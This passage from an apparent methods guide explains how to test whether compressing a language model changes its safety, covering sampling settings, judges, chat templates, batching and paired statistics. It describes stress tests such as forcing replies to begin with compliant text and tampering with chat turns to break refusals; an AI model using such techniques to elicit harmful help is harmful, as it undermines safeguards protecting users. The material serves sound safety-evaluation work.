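| Abbas and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| Kaya, main tests | 0 | 1 | 128 |
| Larsen | 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 | 5 at each temperature | 512 |
| Ferrara | 0.7 | 5 | 4,096 |

With differences this large, the tester has to rerun the baseline under the build's settings rather than copy its score from a paper. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B gave more harmful replies on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while versions of Mistral-7B showed no clear difference. Someone who compared a Llama build at 0.7 with a published baseline at 0 could blame compression for an effect of temperature.

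### Temperature and random seeds

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The program then uses the temperature, T, to turn those scores into probabilities, with a token of score z getting a probability proportional to exp(z / T). Suppose a reply can start with "I", which leads to a refusal, or with "Sure", and "I" scores one point higher. The chance of "Sure" is 27% at a temperature of 1.0, 19% at 0.7 and 3% at 0.3. At 0, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. At any other temperature, it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and the seed is the number that starts the random draws.

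Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies. The next table shows the share that received more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature.

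| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 replies, labels changed for an average of 24.9% of prompts, but this drops to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. Stability also varied with the type of request. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was. A test with many copyright prompts will therefore look noisier than one about self-harm.

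Compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherently at this setting and so failed to give usable help. The study can't confirm this because the judge had no label for incoherent replies, but the result is a reason to keep the coherence check when testing at high temperatures.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied compression and temperature together, testing nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures. A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build's attack success rate was no higher than the baseline's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model before compression, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mainly affected stability. Average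 attack success changed only modestly, but their measure of changing decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0.

Compressing a model and raising its temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This is some reassurance for testers who use only greedy decoding, because a model that shifts little at temperature 0 is less likely to shift a lot at 1.0. But this result is an average over models, and SmolLM3-3B differed considerably from the rest.

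A test needs more replies per prompt to label each prompt reliably than to estimate an overall rate, because random changes in opposite directions partly cancel across hundreds of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, one reply matched the majority label of five replies on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The real agreement is probably a little lower, because the single reply was one of the five. Based on these figures, Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and more at higher temperatures.

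The tester also has to decide how to combine several replies to the same prompt. If each reply has a 2% chance of being harmful, the average rate is 2%, but the chance that at least one of 49 replies is harmful is 1 − 0.98⁴⁹, or 63%. *Q-resafe* (2025), a study of repairing safety in compressed models, includes a test that generates 49 replies per request, varying the temperature and the limits on which tokens the program may draw. Rates from such a test aren't comparable with rates from greedy decoding.

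Sampling can still make the replies differ when the build and the baseline use the same seed. Compression changes the token probabilities slightly, so the same random number can select a different token, after which the two replies diverge. A second sampled run of the baseline shows how many labels change through sampling alone. When Kaya sampled twice from the same 16-bit weights at a temperature of 0.7, the labels differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run, they differed on 18.1% and 19.4%, only slightly more. Ferrara found a similar pattern on one of two benchmarks with Qwen3.6-27B, where builds ranging from 8-bit to 4-bit changed whether any of five answers endorsed a stereotype on 9 to 13% of prompts, about as many as sampling alone would change.

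### Why greedy replies still change

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, so the same weights run in the same way should produce the same text. Kaya regenerated 100 greedy replies from each of two 16-bit models and got identical text every time. The 8-bit builds of the study's three models predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but reproduced only 8%, 35% and 7% of the originals' replies word for word.

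Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so a tiny change in scores can change the reply. Suppose "I" scores 14.02 as the first token and "Sure" scores 14.00. If rounding the weights raises the score of "Sure" by 0.03, the reply starts with "Sure" instead, and every later token depends on that start. At a temperature of 1.0, the same rounding error would raise the chance of "Sure" by less than one percentage point. A greedy test is repeatable, but for prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying, its labels exaggerate small changes in both directions.

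Even repeatability depends on the software. Larsen used vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, and processed prompts in batches of 32. At temperature 0, all five runs gave identical text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and only 17.6% with Qwen2.5-7B. The runs probably differed because the graphics processor added numbers in different orders. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 from left to right, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 comes to 1,010.

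A rerun of the baseline with the prompts in a different order shows how much this matters on a given system. Potraghloo and colleagues did this for one of their mixture-of-experts models, and one label changed in each direction. Cutting the same model from eight experts per token to two turned 147 safe labels into unsafe ones and 4 unsafe labels into safe ones. (Of those 147 replies, 67 were degenerate text, so the coherence check still matters.)

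Greedy decoding is a sensible choice for the main comparison because it needs only one reply per prompt and adds little noise. But most deployed chat models sample, so the tester should repeat the comparison at the deployed temperature, with several replies per prompt from each model.

### Reply length

Every test stops a reply after some maximum number of tokens. If the limit is low, the judge may see only a preamble and not the part that determines the label.

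When Kaya began each reply with a few words of compliance, 85% of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build reached the 128-token limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, began to comply and stopped at about that point. The judge tended to label replies harmful when the text contained harmful content, while Kaya, the human annotator, also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Their labels differed on 27.9% of truncated replies but only 12.9% of complete ones. The estimated rise in harmful replies was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 points by Kaya's (with a wide 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4).

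Truncation can create a false shift in measured safety if compression changes how soon a model starts answering the request. Suppose the baseline starts giving harmful instructions after 50 tokens, while the compressed build first writes a long warning and starts after 150. With a 128-token limit, the build looks safer, although it would give the same help if allowed to finish. A limit can also hide a real safety loss if both models would reach the harmful part only after the cutoff.

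Kaya tested whether truncation caused the shifts by raising the output limit from 128 to 384 tokens on a random subset of 150 prompts. The rise for Qwen2.5-3B was 4.0 points at the shorter limit and 6.0 at the longer one. In the test without a forced beginning, a 10.7-point fall in compliance for Llama-3.2-3B didn't change. Truncation therefore didn't cause the shifts, although 150 prompts are too few to rule out a modest effect on their size.

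The limit on reply length should be high enough that few of the baseline's coherent replies reach it. The tester should report the share of replies that reach the limit for each model, since a large difference suggests that the judge is seeing different parts of the replies. Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a much higher limit, because the reasoning can reach the limit before the answer begins. The reasoning mode must also match, so Ferrara compared every build with its baseline in the same mode.

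### Chat templates and system prompts

Chat models learn to answer in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks where each turn starts and ends. Safety training normally uses this format, so a model that receives a request without it may continue the request as ordinary text instead of refusing. A system prompt is a set of general instructions placed before the first user message.

The template is easy to get wrong when the build and the baseline run in different programs, and the differences can be small. In Kaya's study, Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt if the tester doesn't supply one, and Llama's inserts the current date, so the prompt changes from day to day. Kaya fixed the date. For the builds that ran in llama.cpp, Kaya also converted the prompts to token IDs beforehand and checked that the program processed as many tokens as it received.

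It also helps to run a 16-bit copy in the same program as the compressed build. Kaya compared llama.cpp's 4-bit builds with a 16-bit baseline in llama.cpp. Without that baseline, the measured effect of compression would have included any difference between llama.cpp and the other program, although the 16-bit models behaved similarly in both (differences of 2.5 and 0.8 points, neither significant).

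Compression can also damage a model's use of the chat format. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Quantization Breaks the Format*, using small models meant for phones and similar devices. According to Kaya, they wrote the beginning of a compliant answer into the assistant's turn and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Ferrara likewise describes their attacks on the chat format as breaking 2-bit builds. A build that refuses plain requests may therefore still fail when someone tampers with the turns, so a plain test can't show that its refusals would hold up in software that lets users edit the turns.

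A format failure can occur without any attack. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes failed to end its turn and wrote the user's next message. Kaya found this in 10.5% of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, and in no replies from the other builds checked. The rate was still 8.5% after Kaya expanded the rounded weights back to a 16-bit format, so the fault lay in the weights and not in the software for 4-bit arithmetic.

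A judge may mistake invented turns for part of the real conversation, so Kaya neutralised the template's markers in every reply before judging. The tester should also count how often each model fails to end its turn. If the baseline fails too, the more likely cause is that the program doesn't recognise the model's end marker.

The best system prompt to test with is the one the finished product will use. If that isn't known, the model's default is reasonable, provided both models receive it. Larsen used no system prompt. Fraser and colleagues note earlier evidence that the system prompt and the template affect safety scores, so a report should state both in full.

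### Batching, padding and cache precision

A program usually processes prompts in batches because this is faster. It adds meaningless padding tokens to the shorter prompts in a batch so that all have the same length. In one common form of 8-bit compression, both batching and padding affect the replies, though neither should.

Abbas and colleagues ran 500 multiple-choice questions through six models in four batch arrangements. With LLM.int8(), rearranging the batch changed 0.8 to 6.4% of the answers, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. Repeating the same arrangement changed nothing, so the method is repeatable but sensitive to which prompts share a batch. In two of the six models, rearranging the batch changed more answers than going from 16 bits to 8 did. Padding alone, with questions run one at a time, changed 2.2 to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers in three models.

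LLM.int8() rounds both the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values that pass through the model. If the rounding step is 0.1, activations of 0.2499 and 0.2501 round to 0.2 and 0.3, even though they are almost equal. Changing the batch or the padding produces tiny differences like this at 16 bits too, but there they usually stay tiny. Rounding can turn them into a full step, and thousands of such steps can add up to a different answer.

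There was another possible explanation. LLM.int8() keeps unusually large activations at 16 bits, and it decides which ones to keep by looking at the whole batch, so one prompt could affect the treatment of another. Abbas and colleagues tested the two explanations separately:

- When they turned off the special treatment of large activations, the batch still affected answers in five of the six models, and padding affected them in all three models tested.
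- When they kept practically all activations at 16 bits, both effects fell to the level of the uncompressed model.

Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause the problem, although the experiment doesn't show whether selecting large activations adds to it. NF4 rounds only the weights, and rearranging its batches changed at most 0.4% of answers.

Refusal labels also changed when the prompts were batched differently. Giving SmolLM2-1.7B's 8-bit build the AdvBench prompts in a different order changed 35 labels, with 15 prompts refused only in the original order and 20 only in the new one. Reordering changed 50 of Gemma-3-1B's labels at 8 bits and 7 at 16 bits. Batching made individual labels unreliable, but it didn't explain the overall shift in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose refusal rate rose by 9.2 points from 16 to 8 bits in one order and by 10.0 in the other.

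LLM.int8() is a poor choice of null build because its labels depend on the batch and SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate really did shift. An 8-bit build that rounds only the weights, like Kaya's, is a better choice. If LLM.int8() is the build under test, the tester can run one prompt at a time without padding, or repeat the test with the prompts in a new order. Repeating the test is more realistic for a shared server, where the batch depends on which requests arrive together.

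Some serving programs also compress the key-value cache. If a tester turns this on only for the compressed model, the test will measure two kinds of compression at once. Xu and colleagues found that an 8-bit cache format in vLLM, fp8_e5m2, caused Qwen-2.5-7B to comply with 30.3% of the requests it had previously refused. That was about 150 times the rate in their simulation of an evenly spaced 8-bit cache, so testers can't assume that every 8-bit cache is safe. Both models should use a 16-bit cache unless the test is meant to cover cache compression.

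### Multiple-choice scoring

Many studies add multiple-choice tests of truthfulness or bias to their refusal tests. These tests need no judge, but the choice of scoring method can reverse the result. Abbas and colleagues tested SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 HaluEval questions, each with one correct answer and one made-up answer, and scored the same 4-bit build in four ways.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy from 16 to 4 bits, in points |
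|---|---|
| Cloze, average score per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, total score | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 |

In cloze scoring, the tester places each answer after the question separately and totals or averages the log-probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Log-probabilities are negative, so the total falls as an answer gets longer. Suppose a four-token answer averages −1.0 per token and a ten-token answer averages −0.7. The short answer has the higher total (−4 against −7), but the long one has the higher average. A build that shifts slightly towards long answers can therefore gain accuracy under one rule and not under the other.

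In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the answers, labelled A, B and so on, and the tester checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. Very small models often choose by position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on HaluEval with the correct answer first and 0.5% with it second, which means it chose the first answer almost every time. NF4 changed how often all eight models chose the first answer, raising the rate in some and lowering it in others, by up to 11.0 points. If the correct answer always comes first, as it does in HaluEval's published order, this change looks like a change in truthfulness.

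Averaging over both orders removes much of this problem but doesn't make the scoring rules agree. Abbas and colleagues compared 64 changes caused by compression and found a correlation of only 0.10 between cloze and lettered scoring, although random noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77. Trying every rotation of the answers raised the correlation only to 0.13. The two rules seem to measure different things in these models, which all have fewer than two billion parameters. Larger models may depend less on position, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test that.

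A tester should choose the scoring rule before seeing any results, rotate the order of the answers if they are labeled with letters, and repeat the analysis with the other rule. A change that appears under only one rule is weak evidence that compression affected truthfulness or bias. None of these scores measures refusal, so they can't replace a test of the model's written replies.

### Judge settings

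A language model used as a judge also has a temperature, and testers often forget to set it. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a public safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that called its judge without specifying a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdict on some borderline items changed up to about half the time.

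Tamba set the judge's temperature to 0, which forces it to take the most probable token. This made its verdicts more consistent, but one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer accept a temperature setting, so this remedy isn't always available.

An unstable judge can make the tested model look unstable. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge at its default temperature of 1.0. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. At least 9 of the model's 81 changed decisions at that temperature therefore came from the judge alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 such prompts, so a judge that is steady on one model's replies may be less steady on another's.

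If the build and the baseline give identical replies to a prompt, the judge should label the reply once, and both models should receive that label. For the other replies, the tester can set the judge's temperature to 0 where possible, or take the majority of three verdicts. Labelling both models' replies in one session, in mixed order, prevents an update to the judge from affecting only one of them. Labelling a few hundred replies from each model a second time shows how much of the churn comes from the judge.

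## Choosing enough prompts and testing paired differences

Even with fixed settings and labelled replies, a shift can arise by chance, because a test has a limited number of prompts and some label changes don't reflect a lasting difference between the models. To check whether chance explains the shift, the tester gives the compressed build and the baseline the same prompts and compares their replies prompt by prompt.

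### The exact McNemar test

Kaya gave 562 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B and its default 4-bit build, forced each reply to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant one, and had a judge label the rest of the reply. The numbers in the table are counts of prompts.

| | Build harmful | Build not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline harmful | 68 | 33 |
| Baseline not harmful | 68 | 393 |

The baseline produced harmful output on 101 prompts (18.0%) and the build on 136 (24.2%), a shift of +6.2 points. The 461 prompts on which the two models got the same label add nothing to that figure, which is just (68 − 33) / 562. (It is a coincidence that two of the cells hold 68.)

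The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the 101 changed labels. If compression had no effect on the overall rate, each changed label would be as likely to move towards harm as away from it, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 101 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 68 to 33, in either direction. Here it is about 0.0006, so chance is a poor explanation for the imbalance.

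*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version that tests only for losses in accuracy, which halves the p-value when accuracy drops. But compression can raise or lower a model's harmful compliance, and Kaya's two clearest shifts had opposite signs, so the two-sided test is a better default for safety.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because prompts differ a lot in how easily they draw out a harmful reply. If Kaya's two models had answered separate random sets of 562 prompts, the 95% interval would have been about ±4.8 points. With shared prompts it was ±3.5, and matching that without pairing would have taken nearly 1,060 prompts per model. The gain is larger when the models agree more often. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its cache and attention calculations in 8 bits, accuracy on 25,282 benchmark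 questions fell by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the fall was clearly real. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the fall could have been mistaken for noise.

### Churn and shift

Kaya's results for all three models, again with a forced start, show how far apart churn and shift can be.

| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift (points) | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift (points) |
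|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build changed slightly more labels than Qwen2.5-3B's, but with no net shift. Of the 104 changes, 52 were prompts that the original handled safely and the build did not, and 52 were the reverse. Counting only the newly harmful replies would wrongly suggest a safety loss. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, where the shift is real, the 68 newly harmful replies are 12.1% of prompts, almost double the net change.

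Accuracy tests also show that a similar share of answers can change whether or not accuracy falls. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-bit weights and activations. It lost no accuracy, but 8.7% of its answers changed between right and wrong. In the version with the 8-bit cache, which did lose accuracy, 9.0% changed. A rule that rejected any build with more than 5% churn would have rejected both.

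Churn still matters for some purposes, such as when a business acts on each answer. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public records and found 145 in which the compressed model's score was identical to the original's. In 128 of those, individual answers had changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied models that choose from fixed options, such as which service a bank customer wants. One 4-bit build lost a net six correct answers out of 31,275, but 436 individual answers had become worse.

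In a safety test, the main danger is that opposite changes cancel out. A build might help with more requests about weapons and fewer for copyrighted text, and the total would stay the same. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness tests for medical models, reports simulations in which McNemar's test had almost no power to detect an effect whose direction alternated from case to case. The tester should therefore also check the shift within each category of harm, if the categories are large enough.

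### What a null build adds

The McNemar test already accounts for labels that change at random, so a null build isn't needed to interpret its p-value. The null build is useful for detecting other problems. If this nearly lossless copy's labels shift clearly in one direction, either the copy is less lossless than the tester thought or something else differs between the two runs, such as the prompt format.

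For Qwen2.5-3B, the null build's churn was more than half the 4-bit build's, so most of the 4-bit churn needs no special explanation. The 4-bit build's shift of +6.2 points still needs explaining, because it is much larger than the null build's shift of +0.7 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used two stricter nulls: a second sample from the unmodified model, and speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Any difference in quality had to come from chance or a fault in the experiment, and this check exposed two faults during development. With a Llama model, the speculative decoding null showed a quality difference of −0.14 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. About one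 null in twenty will have an interval that excludes zero by chance, so it is better to rerun a narrow miss before looking for a bug.

The compressed build needs its own rerun as well as the baseline. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server with identical settings, the 16-bit versions of their two models changed 0 and 4 of 2,400 answers, while the versions in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, changed 20 and 22. Those counts are well below the 139 and 136 answers that differed between the NVFP4 builds and their originals, but restarting only the baseline would have made the system look almost perfectly stable.

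### How many prompts

To find the standard error of a paired shift, score each prompt +1 if its label moved towards harm, −1 if it moved away and 0 if it stayed the same. The average score is the shift. The average of the squared scores is the churn, since both +1 and −1 square to 1. The variance of a single score is therefore churn − shift², and for n prompts

standard error = √((churn − shift²) / n)

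with churn and shift written as fractions. At 18% churn and little shift, 100 prompts give √(0.18 / 100) = 0.042, or 4.2 points, and a 95% interval of about ±8 points. Such a test could easily miss a shift as large as Qwen2.5-3B's.

For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the shift has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

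n = 7.85 × (churn − shift²) / shift²

For a 5-point shift with 18% churn, this is 7.85 × 0.1775 / 0.0025, or about 560 prompts.

| True shift | 10% churn | 18% churn | 28% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,520 | 5,490 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,560 | 2,430 |
| 5 points | 310 | 560 | 870 |
| 8 points | 110 | 210 | 340 |

The last column matches SmolLM2-1.7B, the most changeable model in the study by Abbas and colleagues, where 28.1% of its refusal labels changed at 4 bits. A pilot run of the actual build is the best source for the churn figure. A null build's churn is too low to use, since Kaya's 4-bit builds had about twice as much or more.

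The same rule also applies to a finished test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest effect that each of its comparisons could reliably detect, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error. For 200 prompts at 18% churn, that is 8.4 points.

In Kaya's study, a small sample hid an effect. To check that the rounding error itself caused the shift in Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya added that error to the original weights and stored the result at 16 bits. This dense copy should behave almost exactly like the 4-bit build. On the first 150 prompts, it shifted by only +0.7 points, a net change of one prompt, while the real build shifted by +4.7. With 150 prompts and 18% churn, the interval is nearly ±7 points, so the dense copy's result was equally consistent with no effect and a large one, and wasn't good evidence that the rounding error mattered little. On all 562 prompts, the dense copy shifted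 by +4.8 points, with an interval from +1.2 to +8.4.

Small samples can also exaggerate effects, especially when a tester follows up only the most striking results. This happened with Kaya's jailbreak results for Qwen3-4B and with the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, which shifted by −14.5 points on 200 development prompts and −10.3 on 400 new ones. Testers should estimate the size of an effect on prompts that weren't used to select it.

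Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the baseline ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a set of 12,032 questions and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 changes caused by 4-bit compression. Doing the same in a safety test is riskier because it would remove the prompts that the baseline always refuses, and testers most need to catch a build that starts answering those.

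### Floors and ceilings

More prompts of the same kind may not help if the baseline almost never gives harmful help, or almost always does. With no forced start, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful output on 9 of Kaya's 562 prompts and its 4-bit build on 24, a shift of +2.7 points. With two tokens forced, the baseline's rate rose to 10.9% and the shift to +6.8 points. The first result was still significant because so few labels changed (17 towards harm and 2 away). But a shift of 2.7 points looks minor, even though the number of harmful replies nearly tripled.

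At least six labels must change before the test can reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05. Five changes that all go the same way give 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost four AdvBench refusals at 4 bits and gained none, which gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four changes. A baseline that already complies with nearly everything also makes a loss hard to detect, because it has little safety left to lose.

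The tester should run the baseline first and choose prompts on which its refusal rate is well away from 0% and 100%. Harder requests or a forced start to the response can shift that rate, but a forced start tests whether the model recovers after it has begun to comply rather than whether it refuses.

### Related prompts and repeated replies

The calculations so far treat every prompt as independent. Many safety sets contain the same request in several languages or wordings, and the labels for those versions tend to change together. If 100 requests each appear in five wordings whose labels always change together, the 500 prompts carry only as much information as 100, and the true standard error is 2.2 times what the formula gives.

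Real sets fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large for a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in several languages, and three times as large for a reading test with many questions per passage. Duplicates can decide the result of a compression study. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested how well compressed models use software tools, found a difference between a 5-bit and a 4-bit build with a corrected p-value of 0.030. Without "twin" items, apparently near-copies of others, the p-value rose to 0.27.

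The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all versions of each one together, and recalculates the shift. It repeats this thousands of times to measure how much the shift varies. Kaya used this method on the 120 underlying questions in SORRY-Bench, which includes requests rewritten in different styles.

Several replies to one prompt are related in the same way, so five replies to each of 100 prompts don't make 500 prompts. They do reduce the part of the noise that comes from random sampling. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

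variance = (V + W / K) / n

V is the variation between prompts, W is the average variation between replies to the same prompt, and K is the number of replies per prompt. In Miller's example, W is twice V, so using two replies per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and using more can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

The saving can be larger in paired comparisons because much of V cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that the smallest significant difference between two typical models on 164 programming problems is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many replies per problem.

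When each model gives several replies per prompt, the paired difference for a prompt is the build's share of harmful replies minus the baseline's. The standard error is calculated from the spread of these differences across prompts. McNemar's test doesn't fit this data because it needs a single yes-or-no label from each model for each prompt. Repeated replies can also show whether a build has become less predictable. Kaya sampled three replies per prompt from each model and found that 4-bit compression made Qwen2.5-3B's labels less stable, with no clear change for Llama-3.2-3B.

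### Testing many builds

If a study tests eight unaffected models at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 34% chance of finding at least one "significant" shift. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05.

Kaya's 8-bit llama.cpp build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 2.8 points less often than its baseline, with a p-value of 0.027. This was one of four comparisons in its group, so the corrected p-value is 4 × 0.027, or 0.11. Another 8-bit build of the same model showed no shift on the same prompts, which also suggests that the drop was due to chance. The Qwen2.5-3B result remains clearly significant after correction for three models, with a p-value of 0.0019.

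The correction has to cover every test in the group, including those left out of the paper, and the tester should define the group before seeing results. Otherwise, the tester could shrink the group until a favourite result passes. Combining everything into one test avoids the correction but can hide a shift in a single model. Pooled across Kaya's three models, 138 labels moved towards harm and 112 away, with a p-value of 0.11. To catch a shift in a single model, Kübler and colleagues propose taking the largest standardised drop and simulating how often chance alone would produce one that large among the same number of tests.

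### Showing that nothing changed

A non-significant result can mean that the build behaves like the baseline or that the test was too small to tell. An equivalence test separates the two. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest shift that would be acceptable, and then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the shift lies inside it. (A 90% interval fits because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one at each end, each with a 5% error rate.)

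Kaya's margin was ±5 points. All four possible outcomes occur among the study's 4-bit builds.

| Comparison | Shift (points) | Significant? | Within ±5 points? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, eight tokens forced | +6.2 | Yes | No | A shift, possibly large |
| Qwen2.5-3B, nothing forced | +2.7 | Yes | Yes | A shift of under 5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, judge's labels | 0.0 | No | Yes (−3.0 to +3.0) | No shift as large as 5 points |
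| Llama-3.2-3B, human labels | +0.7 | No | No (−9.1 to +10.7) | Undecided |

The last two rows describe the same replies. People labelled only a sample of them, so the interval for the human labels is very wide, and the estimate of +0.7 points from that sample is not evidence of safety.

Equivalence takes slightly more prompts than detecting a shift of the same size. If the true shift is zero, an 80% chance of success requires

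n = 8.56 × churn / margin²

At 18% churn, this is about 620 prompts for a margin of ±5 points and 3,850 for ±2. If the build has shifted by 2 points, a ±5 margin leaves only 3 points to spare, and the required number of prompts roughly doubles. Singh's tables of required sample sizes use a multiplier of 6.18 instead of 8.56. This gives about a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%, because the interval has to stay inside the margin at both ends, so the published sample sizes should be about 39% higher. The smaller multiplier is correct for ruling out only a rise in harmful compliance, because then only the upper end of the interval matters. In that case, about 450 prompts are enough for a 5-point margin.

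The margin should be the smallest change that would alter the decision to release the build. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested whether the software around a model changes its safety scores, chose ±2 points for that reason and repeated the analysis at 1, 3 and 5. Abbas and colleagues, who tested how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, chose a margin of 0.02 because it was several times the average difference between two runs of the same configuration (0.0035) and far below the largest loss they had measured (0.154).

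Either way, researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. A margin calculated from the data afterwards can show which effects are implausibly large, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* points out, but it can't establish that the remaining ones are acceptable. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

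A fixed margin in points also allows a larger relative change when the baseline rate is low. The second row of the table passes at ±5 points even though harmful replies nearly tripled, because the margin is three times the baseline rate of 1.6%. A margin of 1 point or less makes more sense for a model that rarely complies, but it requires more prompts. With churn as low as in that comparison (3.4%), ruling out a 1-point rise would take about 2,100 prompts. A tester who can't run that many can still report the shift and its interval without calling the build equivalent.

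## Testing whether lost capability explains the safety change

A shift that remains after the checks on labels, settings and chance still needs an explanation. Compression usually makes a model a little worse at everything. A weaker model may overlook the harmful purpose of a disguised request, which makes it look less safe, or fail to carry out the request, which makes it look safer. Compression may also change how a model responds to harmful requests while leaving its other abilities almost intact.

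Researchers try to separate these explanations by measuring capability alongside safety. If capability holds steady, general weakening is an unlikely cause of the safety change, provided the measure would have detected it. If both fall, general weakening may or may not be the cause, because the rounding error could have caused each loss separately.

### What the usual capability measures miss

Perplexity is the easiest check to run, and it can catch a badly broken build, as in Kaya's failed GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, where it rose about 11,000-fold. But perplexity averages over every token, while a refusal can depend on one. Suppose compression lowers the probability of the word that opens a refusal from 0.9 to 0.4 and changes nothing else in a 200-token text. The average log-loss per token rises by ln(0.9 / 0.4) / 200, or 0.004, so perplexity rises by only 0.4%. Ordinary reference text contains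 few refusals, so even that small rise may not appear.

Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache stopped refusing some prompts while its perplexity rose by only 3%, which Xu and colleagues call a silent safety failure. But it also started refusing nearly as many other prompts, so its overall refusal rate barely changed either. LLaMA-3.1-8B with a 3-bit cache is closer to the opposite case. Its perplexity rose to 31.0, but only 1.7% of its refusals turned into compliance (and the judge may have counted some garbled text as refusal).

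Task accuracy can reveal lost knowledge that perplexity misses, but it can also rise while refusal falls. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the two models that lost the most AdvBench refusals at 4 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B and SmolLM2-360M, also gained the most accuracy on HaluEval (9.7 and 6.1 points). Lettered scoring reversed the larger gain, so a tester could have concluded that the model's capability rose or fell depending on the scoring method.

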